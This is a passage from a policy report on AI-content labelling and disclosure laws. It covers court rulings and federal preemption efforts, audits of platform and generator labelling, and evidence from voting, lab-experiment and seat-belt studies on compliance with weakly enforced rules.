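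In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), made permanent its October 2024 injunction against California's law on election deepfakes. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law covered only certain subjects, penalised fakes that might harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the New Hampshire robocalls among the state's examples.

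California lost because it had not used the least restrictive means. Mendez noted that people could already sue over defamation and invasions of privacy. The state could have limited the law to false statements about when and where to vote, or to lies that actually intimidate voters. It could also have paid to educate the public. Nor had it shown that fact-checking by users would fail.

Mendez also ruled against the notice required on satire. California compared it to the disclosures that campaign law requires, but he found that forcing a satirist to add a notice interferes with creative expression. The notice had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Article 50 of the EU AI Act avoids part of this problem because its disclosure rule is looser for satire.

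The district court's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, and some labelling requirements for political deepfakes could still survive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen said that 20 states had passed laws with the same core approach, but that California's law had unusual features, including the size of its notice. A state that required a smaller notice and exempted parody would have a better case, though it would still have to explain why it regulates only some political speech.

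Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, on different grounds. It would have required social networks to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that Mendez found that the whole law conflicts with Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

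Platforms could try the same argument against California's duty to display provenance data, which begins in January 2027. Their case looks weaker there, because California will only require them to report information already in the file. It will not require them to remove anything or hold them liable for a user's false statement.

### The 2026 ruling on training data

A newer case concerns a different kind of AI disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their models' training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products. He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the case had little to do with misleading advertising.

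Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that California's win was qualified. Bernal said it was too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in June 2026.

A chatbot notice should be easier to defend than a training-data summary, because it corrects a mistake the customer might make during the conversation. Hidden marks in images are harder to defend because, although they state facts about a company's product, they also go into pictures that users may want for art or politics. California dropped visible labels from its AI Transparency Act in September 2026, so it at least avoided a notice that could cover a satirist's picture. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements, and to connect those facts to products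 people use.

### The executive order against state AI laws

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose certain federal broadband money. The order told the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws, including any that compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment, so labelling laws are possible targets.

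An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, made this point in an op-ed four days after Trump signed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, or pressure the state to back down by threatening its funding. The White House also said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports. Most chatbot disclosure laws could fit that description.

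Reports differ on how far the administration has gone. In June, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money. In late November, Broadband Breakfast mentioned suits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced that law in May, before any court had ruled, with one that relies mainly on notices. The order may therefore have put pressure on Colorado without creating a legal rule that would invalidate a labelling law elsewhere.

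In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a state law such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

### The bills in Congress

Congress can override state laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have covered state laws "related to AI development" (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*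 (2026).

By late November the leading bill was the narrower FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, or laws that apply to everyone, such as California's unfair competition law, which the Attorney General uses to enforce the BOT Act. On 19 November Trahan called for a further change that would make federal law a minimum and let states keep stricter rules.

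Neither text had become law by early December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then will have to start again.

The table shows the likely effect of each measure on the main labelling laws. These effects depend largely on how courts would define a developer, especially where one company both builds and runs a chatbot.

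| State law | Executive order | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOT Act | Unlikely target, because it concerns deception | Probably unaffected, because it regulates use | Unaffected; rules for users are exempt |
| California AI Transparency Act: marks added by providers | Possible target | Probably blocked for three years if marking counts as development | Probably unaffected, unless marking counts as transparency about risks |
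| California AI Transparency Act: notices on platforms | Possible target | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected |
| Utah, New York and California chatbot laws | Unlikely targets, because they protect consumers and children | Probably unaffected, unless design duties count as development | Mostly unaffected; rules for deployers and minors are exempt |
| State labels on election deepfakes | Possible targets on free-speech grounds | Probably unaffected | Unaffected where the duty falls on the person who publishes |

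The provider's marking duty is the most exposed to legal challenge, but blocking it might not stop large providers from marking their output. OpenAI and Google would still have to mark output for users in the EU under Article 50, and might find it simpler to mark everything than to maintain an unmarked version for Americans. A small American company with no European users would not have this reason to keep marking its output.

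## How much machine-made content is labelled now

Social platforms label many of the AI-made images and videos that people post, but they miss most realistic fakes about subjects such as war and politics. The best recent evidence is an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues in August and September 2026. They found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes they identified in high-risk subjects, and on 61% of the AI-made files they uploaded themselves. The rate may be lower for the deepfakes because the people who posted them had removed any hidden mark identifying them as AI-made, whereas nearly all the uploaded files still had one.

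### How the auditors chose and judged posts

At the end of August, the auditors opened new accounts and searched each platform for 20 keywords. Fifteen, including "war", "putin", "migrants" and "storm", related to risks to elections, public debate and safety that the EU's Digital Services Act expects the largest platforms to reduce. The other five, such as "madewithai", referred to AI directly. The auditors collected 150 posts per keyword on each platform, or 12,000 in total. They had 10,722 left after removing duplicates, posts from before late August 2023, and posts that combined several pictures or videos.

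They then drew 500 posts at random, 125 from each platform, with four-fifths coming from the risk keywords. At least two of three researchers judged each post. They first looked for clear signs that software had generated the content or altered it beyond ordinary editing. If they found any, they applied the European Commission's reading of "deep fake", which includes realistic scenes of people, places or events that don't exist but plausibly could. They judged this as someone with little digital experience might after watching once at normal speed. They ignored visible AI watermarks at this stage, so an openly marked fake still counted.

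When two researchers judged the same post, they agreed on whether it was a deepfake about 84% of the time, and they settled the other cases by discussion. An inspector applying Article 50 would face the same kind of borderline cases, and a company's lawyers would dispute the inspector's judgment.

### What the platforms had labelled

The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk keywords. Platforms had labelled 14 of those 43, or 33%. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. For AI content in this group, labelling rates on individual platforms ranged from 20% to 50%, but these are based on even fewer posts, so they can't be used to rank the platforms. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

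The researchers probably missed some of the best fakes, because they counted a post only if they saw clear signs that AI had generated it. Five posts they had judged unclear or apparently genuine turned out to have a platform's AI label. A platform can sometimes read a hidden mark in a file that looks perfect to a specialist. The true labelling rate could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one, depending on how many of the missed fakes still had the mark.

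Individual posters disclosed little. Only one of the deepfakes found with the risk keywords had an AI keyword in its caption. In the full collection, posters had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok, and the platforms had added most of the rest. If posters also added about 40% of the labels on risky deepfakes, they would have labelled only about 13% of those deepfakes. The real figure is probably lower, because the full collection includes posts tagged "madewithai", whose posters had already decided to disclose their use of AI.

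X does not require creators to label AI content, and Instagram's rule leaves out still images. Every label on TikTok and X was directly visible, but 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. AI labels appeared on 19% of all Instagram posts from the risk keywords, compared with 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. These totals include genuine posts, so X's figure could be low partly because its users posted less AI content.

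Rijsbosch and colleagues did not set out to measure legal compliance, and a missing label in their sample does not necessarily break any law. The Digital Services Act does not strictly require labels, and Article 50 exempts people who post deepfakes in a personal capacity. Roughly half of the posts from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube also went online before July, when Article 50 did not yet apply. The results do not represent all content on the four platforms, because the auditors chose the keywords and the platforms' recommendation systems determined which posts appeared.

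The audit also covers only posts that were still online, and platforms remove a great deal. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examines the reports that platforms must file in the EU when they restrict content. Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million reports in the category "synthetic media". About 130 million of these were about removing posts, 19 million about making posts less prominent, and only 1.42 million about labelling them. These figures don't show what share of AI content platforms label, because Facebook and Instagram filed nearly all the reports, the database does not establish that they removed a post because it was synthetic, and platforms may add many labels without reporting them. But the figures suggest that a platform with few labels could still be acting against fakes in other ways.

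### Test uploads from ten AI tools

To test the platforms on files of known origin, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, so the researchers had 17 files. On 21 September they posted the files from an empty account on each platform, but only the videos on YouTube, and checked for labels 24 hours later.

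The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Excluding uploads of two files from the company Luma that had no machine-readable mark, they labelled 34 of 52, or about 65%. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, which suggests they can read marks reliably when they look for the right ones. TikTok did not label either file from OpenAI, and YouTube did not label OpenAI's video, although the files had C2PA records and both platforms say they read that standard. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but none from the other six tools.

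These failures are harder to excuse than the missing labels on deepfakes, because nobody was trying to evade detection. A regulator could also find such failures in an afternoon and order a company to fix them.

The auditors then downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. TikTok consistently attached its own mark to the files it had labelled, but the other platforms mostly did not. If someone downloads a labelled video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore have no mark to detect. California's ban on knowingly removing provenance data starts in January 2027, so repeating this test next year would show whether the ban has had any effect.

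### Earlier audits

Earlier audits mostly found lower rates. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group AI Forensics, covered the top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About half of the AI content the researchers found on TikTok had a label. On Instagram they found only 13 AI posts, of which three (23%) had a label. They also traced over 80% of the AI content in TikTok's results to accounts that specialise in producing it in bulk. Labelling each of those accounts would have covered most of that content and required far fewer decisions from TikTok.

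Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran its first upload test in October 2025. Five platforms labelled 169 of its 516 posts, or about 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test, from March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%.

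| Audit | What the auditors checked | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI posts found by searching | 23% (of 13 posts) | About half | Not tested | Not tested |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Uploads from three companies' tools | 14% | About a third | About half | Not tested |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Uploads from ten tools | 82% | 59% | 63% | 41% |

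In the table, Instagram's score rises almost sixfold in six months. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the tests differ too much to say how much. Stanusch and colleagues counted AI hashtags and captions as labels, while upload tests leave out the creator's own disclosure. Indicator found that the device used for uploading affected the result. The September audit used one account and 17 files, so each file moved Instagram's score by six percentage points. Results also depend on which AI tools made the test content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a commentary from the news industry's technical standards body, reports that in March YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models but did not recognise some images from Meta AI.

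Indicator's two tests are the best evidence of a trend, because the same organisation ran both. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October, before either Article 50 or the California AI Transparency Act applied.

Platforms have also taken over some of the labelling from creators. In August 2025, AI Forensics studied TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk and found that creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 without a regulator forcing it to, and the share of its posts with AI labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, the company did not describe the change as a response to the law, although it came less than three months before Article 50 applied.

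### Whether AI companies mark their output

Platforms can read a mark only if the AI company has added one. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators more than a year before Article 50 applied. They made at least two pictures with each, one of a PhD student and one intended as an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They looked for signs of marking in the files, the companies' documentation and any published code.

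Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) added a machine-readable mark to at least some pictures. Eight of the ten companies that had built both the model and the product did so, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. Most of those 40 ran on someone else's model, and a model developer's marks did not automatically carry over to apps that other companies built on the model. A regulator who tested only the best-known products would have missed most of the systems that added no marks.

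Visible labels were rarer still. Nine systems could put one on the picture, and in five of those the user could avoid it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. Companies were in effect charging for unlabelled pictures, which suggests that many would not label pictures permanently unless they had to.

If someone had picked one of those 50 generators at random and posted the result on a platform that labels 65% of marked files, the chance of a label would have been roughly one in four. Most people use the larger products, so the average picture had a better chance. But a person who wanted to avoid a mark could choose from 31 well-known systems without installing a model on a laptop.

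No one has repeated the full test since Article 50 took effect. Nine of the ten tools in the September 2026 upload test added marks, but all ten were popular products and most came from large companies.

The new duties also include offering tools that let the public check for marks, and many companies were late with them. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies in August 2026 for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. All 13 had enough monthly traffic to come under the California Act, but seven seemed to have no dedicated public tool. Only one company's tool recognised all the images from its own generator. The companies without tools seem to have breached the California Act, which applied immediately. It is less clear that they breached Article 50, because systems already on the market still had a grace period.

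Still, the laws had changed what some companies did. Indicator notes that several committed to watermarks only after the two laws took effect, and EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that Meta and TikTok were among the companies that introduced detection tools over the summer. This supports the argument that companies respond to a law before anyone enforces it. But such a response can achieve little if nobody checks that it works, as when a detection tool doesn't recognise its owner's images.

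### Political advertisements

Campaign advertising should be one of the easier places to enforce a label, since advertisers have to give their names. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 advertisements that used AI in the 2026 US campaign as of early September, and 69% of them did not disclose it. These accounted for 78% of the spending on the 164, so they cost about 1.6 times as much on average as those with a disclosure. The campaigns that did not disclose were therefore not mainly ones too poor to afford legal advice.

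More than 220 campaign advertisements had used AI by mid-October, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), and most still did not disclose this to voters.

The project found its examples by following news reports, watching for AI imagery and searching for AI disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers makes disclosed advertisements easier to find, so the true undisclosed share may be higher. Relying on news coverage could instead make the undisclosed share look too high, because journalists are more likely to write about a deceptive fake than a properly labelled one.

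These figures, like those for missing labels on social media, do not measure how often the law is broken. Federal law does not require the disclosure. More than 30 states have some law on AI in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's summary, but those laws vary and often cover only deceptive images of real people.

At least one prominent advertisement ran in a state that does require disclosure. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second video from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. It shows AI-generated versions of his opponent, Governor Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walking through a park. The words "paid for by Blakeman for New York" stay on the screen, but the video never mentions AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections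 in August, alleging that Blakeman's advertisements broke the law.

OPB (2026) reported in July that the Oregon Secretary of State's office was investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate, over AI videos he had posted. The investigation was a test case for a law the state had passed two years earlier. Lockwood had already lost his primary, so a penalty could no longer help the voters who had seen the videos.

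Neither case required anyone to trace an anonymous account, so both weaken the claim that authorities can enforce labelling as long as they know who posted the content. A campaign can gain from an unlabelled fake before election day and deal with the complaint afterwards. Large AI companies are in a different position, because they will still be selling the same product when the regulator finishes its investigation.

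### Text posts and chatbots

These audits cover only images and video. None measures how many AI-written posts are labelled, or how many customer-service chatbots tell people that they are machines. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the bots that California set out to regulate in 2018.

The gap for text posts exists partly because they are hard to audit. Auditors can often spot a generated video by looking closely, but they can't reliably identify a forty-word AI comment, and if they used a detector, they would be measuring its errors along with the missing labels. They could avoid this problem by uploading comments they know a machine wrote. They would probably find almost no automatic labels outside China, because the detection methods that platforms have described mostly depend on the platforms' own AI tools or on metadata, and a pasted comment has no metadata.

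United Nations University reports that Anthropic puts a hidden mark in text from models launched on or after 2 August 2026, including for users outside the EU, and that Google uses its SynthID watermark on text as well as images. Older Anthropic models did not yet have the mark when the report appeared. Anthropic's starting date is the day Article 50 took effect, which is strong evidence that the law changed a large company's behaviour.

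Chatbots would be much easier to audit. A researcher could pick 300 companies at random from those with a support chat, open each chat, save the first screen and ask whether she was talking to a person. That would give the share of companies that disclose their chatbots to within about six percentage points. For now, the main evidence is a legislative committee's description of disclosure as the industry standard and WIRED's examples of bots that claimed to be human. Neither source shows how common disclosure is, because the committee did not count chatbots and WIRED was looking for failures.

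### The enforcement record

The BOT Act has applied since July 2019, and there seems to be no publicly reported case under it. A warning letter or private settlement could have escaped notice. A prosecutor would also sue under California's unfair competition law, which makes it harder to recognise a case as a BOT Act case. Still, seven years without a well-known case is a poor record for a law about accounts that are meant to be public.

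The lack of cases does not prove that people ignore the Act. Shops and banks may have disclosed their bots because the Act required it. Nobody can separate that effect from ordinary business practice without a measure of disclosure before and after 2019. The record does show that operators have had little reason to fear the $2,500 penalty, since the chance of having to pay it appears to be below 1 in 1,000.

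There also seems to have been no public action under the California AI Transparency Act by early December 2026. The seven companies without a detection tool were obvious candidates for one. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that had no tool from 2 August to 30 September would owe $300,000. Some of those companies may comply now, since the amended Act lets them use a third party's tool. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that private citizens cannot sue, so a user who finds that a company has no tool can only complain.

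California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been active against AI companies on matters other than labelling. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. He sued the company in November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the case as one about developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, not about missing marks. His office is evidently willing to take on a very large company, but it has limited staff, and a missing watermark will usually seem less urgent than a cybersecurity incident.

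In the EU, no fine or formal order under Article 50 seems to have become public, which is unsurprising because the grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December. China is the only country so far with a substantial record of penalties for missing labels.

An authority that wanted a first case under Article 50 could start with the companies that offer image generators rather than with an anonymous poster. It could repeat the 2025 test of 50 image generators, which three university researchers ran with ordinary accounts and freely available software, and write to every company whose images still have no mark.

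## What other hard-to-enforce laws did to behaviour

The European and Californian labelling rules are only months old, and nobody measured how many bots identified themselves before or after the BOT Act. Older laws offer better evidence on whether people obey a rule when penalties are small or rare. Researchers have measured what happened when governments required people to vote or wear seat belts but did little to enforce it, and have tested the same question in experiments where students played games for money. The rules requiring disclosure in advertising emails and influencers' paid posts are more like AI labelling rules, and compliance with both was much worse.

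### Voting duties with token fines

In 1951, five Swiss cantons (regions) fined people who did not vote. The most common fine was one franc, less than a dollar. Four of the five later abolished the duty to vote and the fine: Aargau in 1971, St Gallen in 1979, and Thurgau and Zurich in 1985. Funk (2007), in *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, used these changes to test whether the duty itself had brought people to the polls. If people had cared only about the fine, abolishing such a small one should have hardly changed turnout.

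The working paper, Funk (2004), covers national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999. It compares turnout before and after each canton abolished the duty to vote with the trend elsewhere, allowing for differences in age, education and unemployment. Abolishing the duty lowered turnout by about 10 percentage points, or by about 6 when larger cantons are given more weight.

Those averages depend heavily on Aargau, where turnout fell by 16 to 18 points. Zurich had no detectable fall. In St Gallen, turnout had already dropped sharply before the law changed, so the canton may have dropped the duty because fewer people were voting. When Funk allowed each canton its own long-term trend, only Aargau still had a clear effect. About 80% of Aargau's eligible voters were voting when the duty ended, compared with 40% to 50% in the other three cantons, which suggests that a weak law affects behaviour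 most where most people already obey it.

Aargau's fine was only 2 to 4 francs, so dropping it is unlikely to explain the fall in turnout there. Most cantons introduced postal voting over the same period, and turnout did not rise significantly even though people no longer had to go to the polls. People who did not respond to that convenience would hardly have responded to a few francs. But the cantons did collect the fines, usually by sending a yearly bill or adding them to people's taxes. This reminded non-voters of their duty every year, and the local official who collected the money knew who they were. Though weak, this enforcement went further than any known enforcement of the BOT Act.

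Austria's states had compulsory voting at different times, and Hoffman, León and Lombardi estimate in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* that it raised turnout by roughly 10 percentage points between 1949 and 2010. Local authorities rarely fined non-voters and accepted many excuses, including work commitments, according to the World Economic Forum's *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016). *Compulsory Voting and Political Participation* (2019) compares only municipalities on either side of a border between two Austrian states and finds a smaller gain of 3.5 percentage points, which disappeared completely once voting was no longer compulsory.

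In 2015, the Indian state of Karnataka made voting compulsory without setting a penalty. Turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 points, according to a study by Shane Singh and Reshikesav Rajan that the University of Georgia describes in *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*. Some villagers may have mistakenly assumed they would be punished for not voting, in which case fear of punishment explains part of the rise.

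The widest comparison of a law with and without enforcement is *Is compulsory voting a solution to low and declining turnout?* (Kostelka, Singh and Blais, 2022), which examined 1,421 national elections in 116 countries between 1945 and 2017. Compulsory voting raised turnout by 7.5 to 10 percentage points where the state never punished non-voters, and by 14.5 to 18.5 points where it punished at least some of them. An unenforced duty therefore raised turnout a little over half as much as an enforced one. The state's ability to find and punish non-voters affected turnout, but the kind of penalty did not.

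The unenforced duty to vote also did not stop the long decline in turnout in many democracies since about 1970, while turnout held up in countries that enforced penalties. Kostelka and colleagues cite several studies that found no lasting habit of voting after a duty ended, and surveys in Australia and Belgium in which a sizeable share of people said they would stop voting if they could. These results are evidence against the hope that operators would get into the habit of disclosing under a labelling law and continue without it.

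Compulsory voting differs from bot disclosure in most of the ways that matter. It applies to every eligible adult, officials keep a list of who voted, and a person who stays at home saves an hour but earns nothing. The most similar bot operator is a hobbyist whose account posts tide times, who also has little to gain from disobeying. A company that runs fifty accounts posing as customers has a great deal to gain, and no official has a list of those accounts.

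### Experiments with small penalties

Researchers can use laboratory games to test how people behave when they gain by breaking a rule. In a public-goods game, each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns the most if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

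Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, added a rule that everyone must contribute everything. The figures here come from the working paper, Tyran and Feld (2002), *Why People Obey the Law*. The 102 students played anonymously in groups of three, with 20 points each. Before any fine, a player gained 10 points by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. A mild fine of 4 points reduced that gain to 6 points, worth about $2.70, while a severe fine of 14 points left her 4 points worse off than if she had contributed.

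When the experimenters imposed the rule, the mild fine raised contributions very little. Students contributed 30% of their points with no rule, 38% with the mild fine and 93% with the severe one. The difference between 30% and 38% could easily be due to chance.

Other students voted on whether to have the mild fine. Contributions averaged 64% in groups that adopted it and 22% in groups that rejected it. Students who voted against the fine and lost contributed 68%, about the same as those who voted for it and won, while students who voted for it and lost contributed only 17%. The data therefore do not support the explanation that cooperative people voted yes and would have contributed anyway.

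The vote seems to have worked by changing what players expected of one another. Students expected the other two players to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither supported the mild fine, and about 95% if both did. Students who expected more from others also contributed more themselves.

Bot operators seldom vote on the rules that bind them. The European code of practice has a little in common with the successful groups, because companies chose to join it and can see who else has signed. But the companies also had a legal reason to sign, while the students had no legal reason to vote yes. The imposed fine, which made no significant difference, is the better comparison for operators who don't regard California's legislature as their own government.

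*Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) tested whether the wording of a rule matters when the financial incentives stay the same. In the experiment, 108 students in Siena played in groups of six with 20 tokens each. The instructions required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session. Each player had a 1-in-12 chance of being audited. An audited player lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum and gained 1.2 for every token above it.

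This design kept the financial incentive the same in all three sessions. Contributing one more token cost a player 0.6 tokens on average, whatever the minimum was. A student who gave nothing when the rule required 16 tokens saved 11.2 and faced an average penalty of 1.6, so the risk of an audit was too small to make obeying worthwhile financially.

Students nevertheless gave an average of 8.30 tokens when the minimum was 0, 9.36 when it was 4, and 15.05 when it was 16. The low minimum was less than most people were already giving, and it made no significant difference. The high one nearly doubled contributions, partly because students expected others to comply. But students also said they would give more however much the rest of the group gave, so the rule seems to have changed what they thought they ought to do as well.

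Those students made their decision once, whereas a bot operator decides every day whether to comply and can see that nobody has been punished. *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2006) found that, in a repeated game, a stated duty slowed the decline in contributions but could not sustain cooperation.

Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch found an even weaker lasting effect in *Asymmetric obligations* (2011). Their 156 students in Bonn played ten rounds in fixed pairs, with 100 units each per round and the same 1-in-12 audit. In the first round, pairs in which both players had to give at least 80 units contributed 150 between them, while pairs with a minimum of 20 contributed 106. Over all ten rounds, the averages were 117 and 103, a difference that could be due to chance.

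In the last round, about half of the students with the high minimum gave less than 20 units, compared with about 30% of those with the low one. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch suggest that breaking a rule feels equally bad however far short a person falls, so someone who can't face giving the required 80 may as well give nothing as give 79. By the same reasoning, though nobody has tested this on labels, an operator who finds it too burdensome to label every post might stop labelling altogether, even if he would have complied with a rule that required only a notice on his profile.

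The evidence conflicts on whether rules with no penalty change behaviour. According to Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, Galbiati and Vertova's earlier work showed that such rules were too weak to have a significant effect, and Funk found that abolishing a Swiss voting duty affected turnout only in cantons that had charged a fine. But *How laws affect behavior* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2014) reports a sizeable effect even without incentives, and a stronger one with small penalties and rewards. The evidence from Karnataka is consistent with these later findings. A token penalty probably helps, if only by reminding people that the rule exists.

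Small legal penalties can also discourage people from policing each other. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) reports an experiment in which legal sanctions partly replaced the punishments that players would have imposed themselves, although compliance still rose overall. A law can also change opinion without changing conduct. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) showed, in experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, that legal thresholds affect what people regard as socially acceptable. The experiments measured attitudes to described behaviour, so they support the expressive theory's claim that laws change norms but leave open whether those changes affect what people do.

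These games are closer than voting to running a hidden bot, because the players were anonymous and earned more by breaking the rule. But they also overstate the effect a law would have, since every student had just read the rule, the sums were a few dollars, and the people who lost out were in the same room. A man posting invented complaints about a bus depot may never have heard of the rule, and he won't meet his readers.

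### Seat belts and the power to stop a car

American seat-belt laws come close to a natural experiment on enforcement, because states imposed the same duty but gave police different powers to enforce it. Under a primary law, an officer can stop and fine a driver just for not wearing a belt, while under a secondary law the officer can fine the driver only after stopping the car for something else, such as speeding.

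New York passed the first state law requiring seat belt use in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed by 1997. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all the states from 1983 to 1997. Most of their figures on belt use came from trained observers counting at junctions, so those figures don't depend on drivers' honesty. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year.

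Before states had any seat belt law, average seat belt use was 30%. Secondary laws raised use by about 11 percentage points and primary laws by about 22, so a state starting at that average would reach about 41% with a secondary law and about 52% with a primary law.

The second 11 points can reasonably be credited to enforcement, since the two kinds of law differ mainly in what the police may do. The first 11 are better read as the effect of a law with weak enforcement, because secondary laws do lead to fines, and a driver who often speeds has some reason to fear one. The law alone probably achieved less. Still, the proportion is close to the one for voting, where an unenforced duty also had about half the effect of an enforced one.

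The evidence on road deaths is less clear. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. Primary laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which was almost zero under one newer statistical method. But a separate analysis of states that upgraded from a secondary to a primary law showed no clear further fall in deaths. Belt use is a better measure of obedience than deaths, which also depend on roads, cars and emergency care.

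US seat belt use kept rising, from about 71% in 2000 to about 90% in 2016, according to The Journalist's Resource. Many states moved in those years to primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, but people also bought cars that chimed until the driver buckled up. The chime is similar to disclosure that a chatbot's supplier switches on by default.

Seat-belt laws apply to drivers and passengers, and a police officer or anyone else in the car can often see when someone is breaking them. Someone who doesn't wear a belt avoids a moment's discomfort but risks their own life. Labelling a bot, by contrast, burdens the operator and benefits other people, so a labelling law should achieve less compliance than a seat-belt law with the same enforcement.

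The secondary seat-belt law may still be a useful model. Investigators who catch an operator for fraud or for falsifying a phone number, as they did after the New Hampshire robocall, could add a charge for the missing AI label without having to search for unlabelled posts. Judging by the seat-belt figures, a rule enforced only this way could still influence people who have little reason to break it.

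### "ADV:" in the subject line

Advertising email was an early target of laws to label unwanted messages that cost almost nothing to send. From January 1999, California required senders of unsolicited commercial email to begin the subject line with "ADV:", or "ADV:ADLT" if the advertisement was for adults only. More than a dozen other states adopted similar rules. The label was meant to let people recognise an advertisement at a glance or have their software delete it unread.

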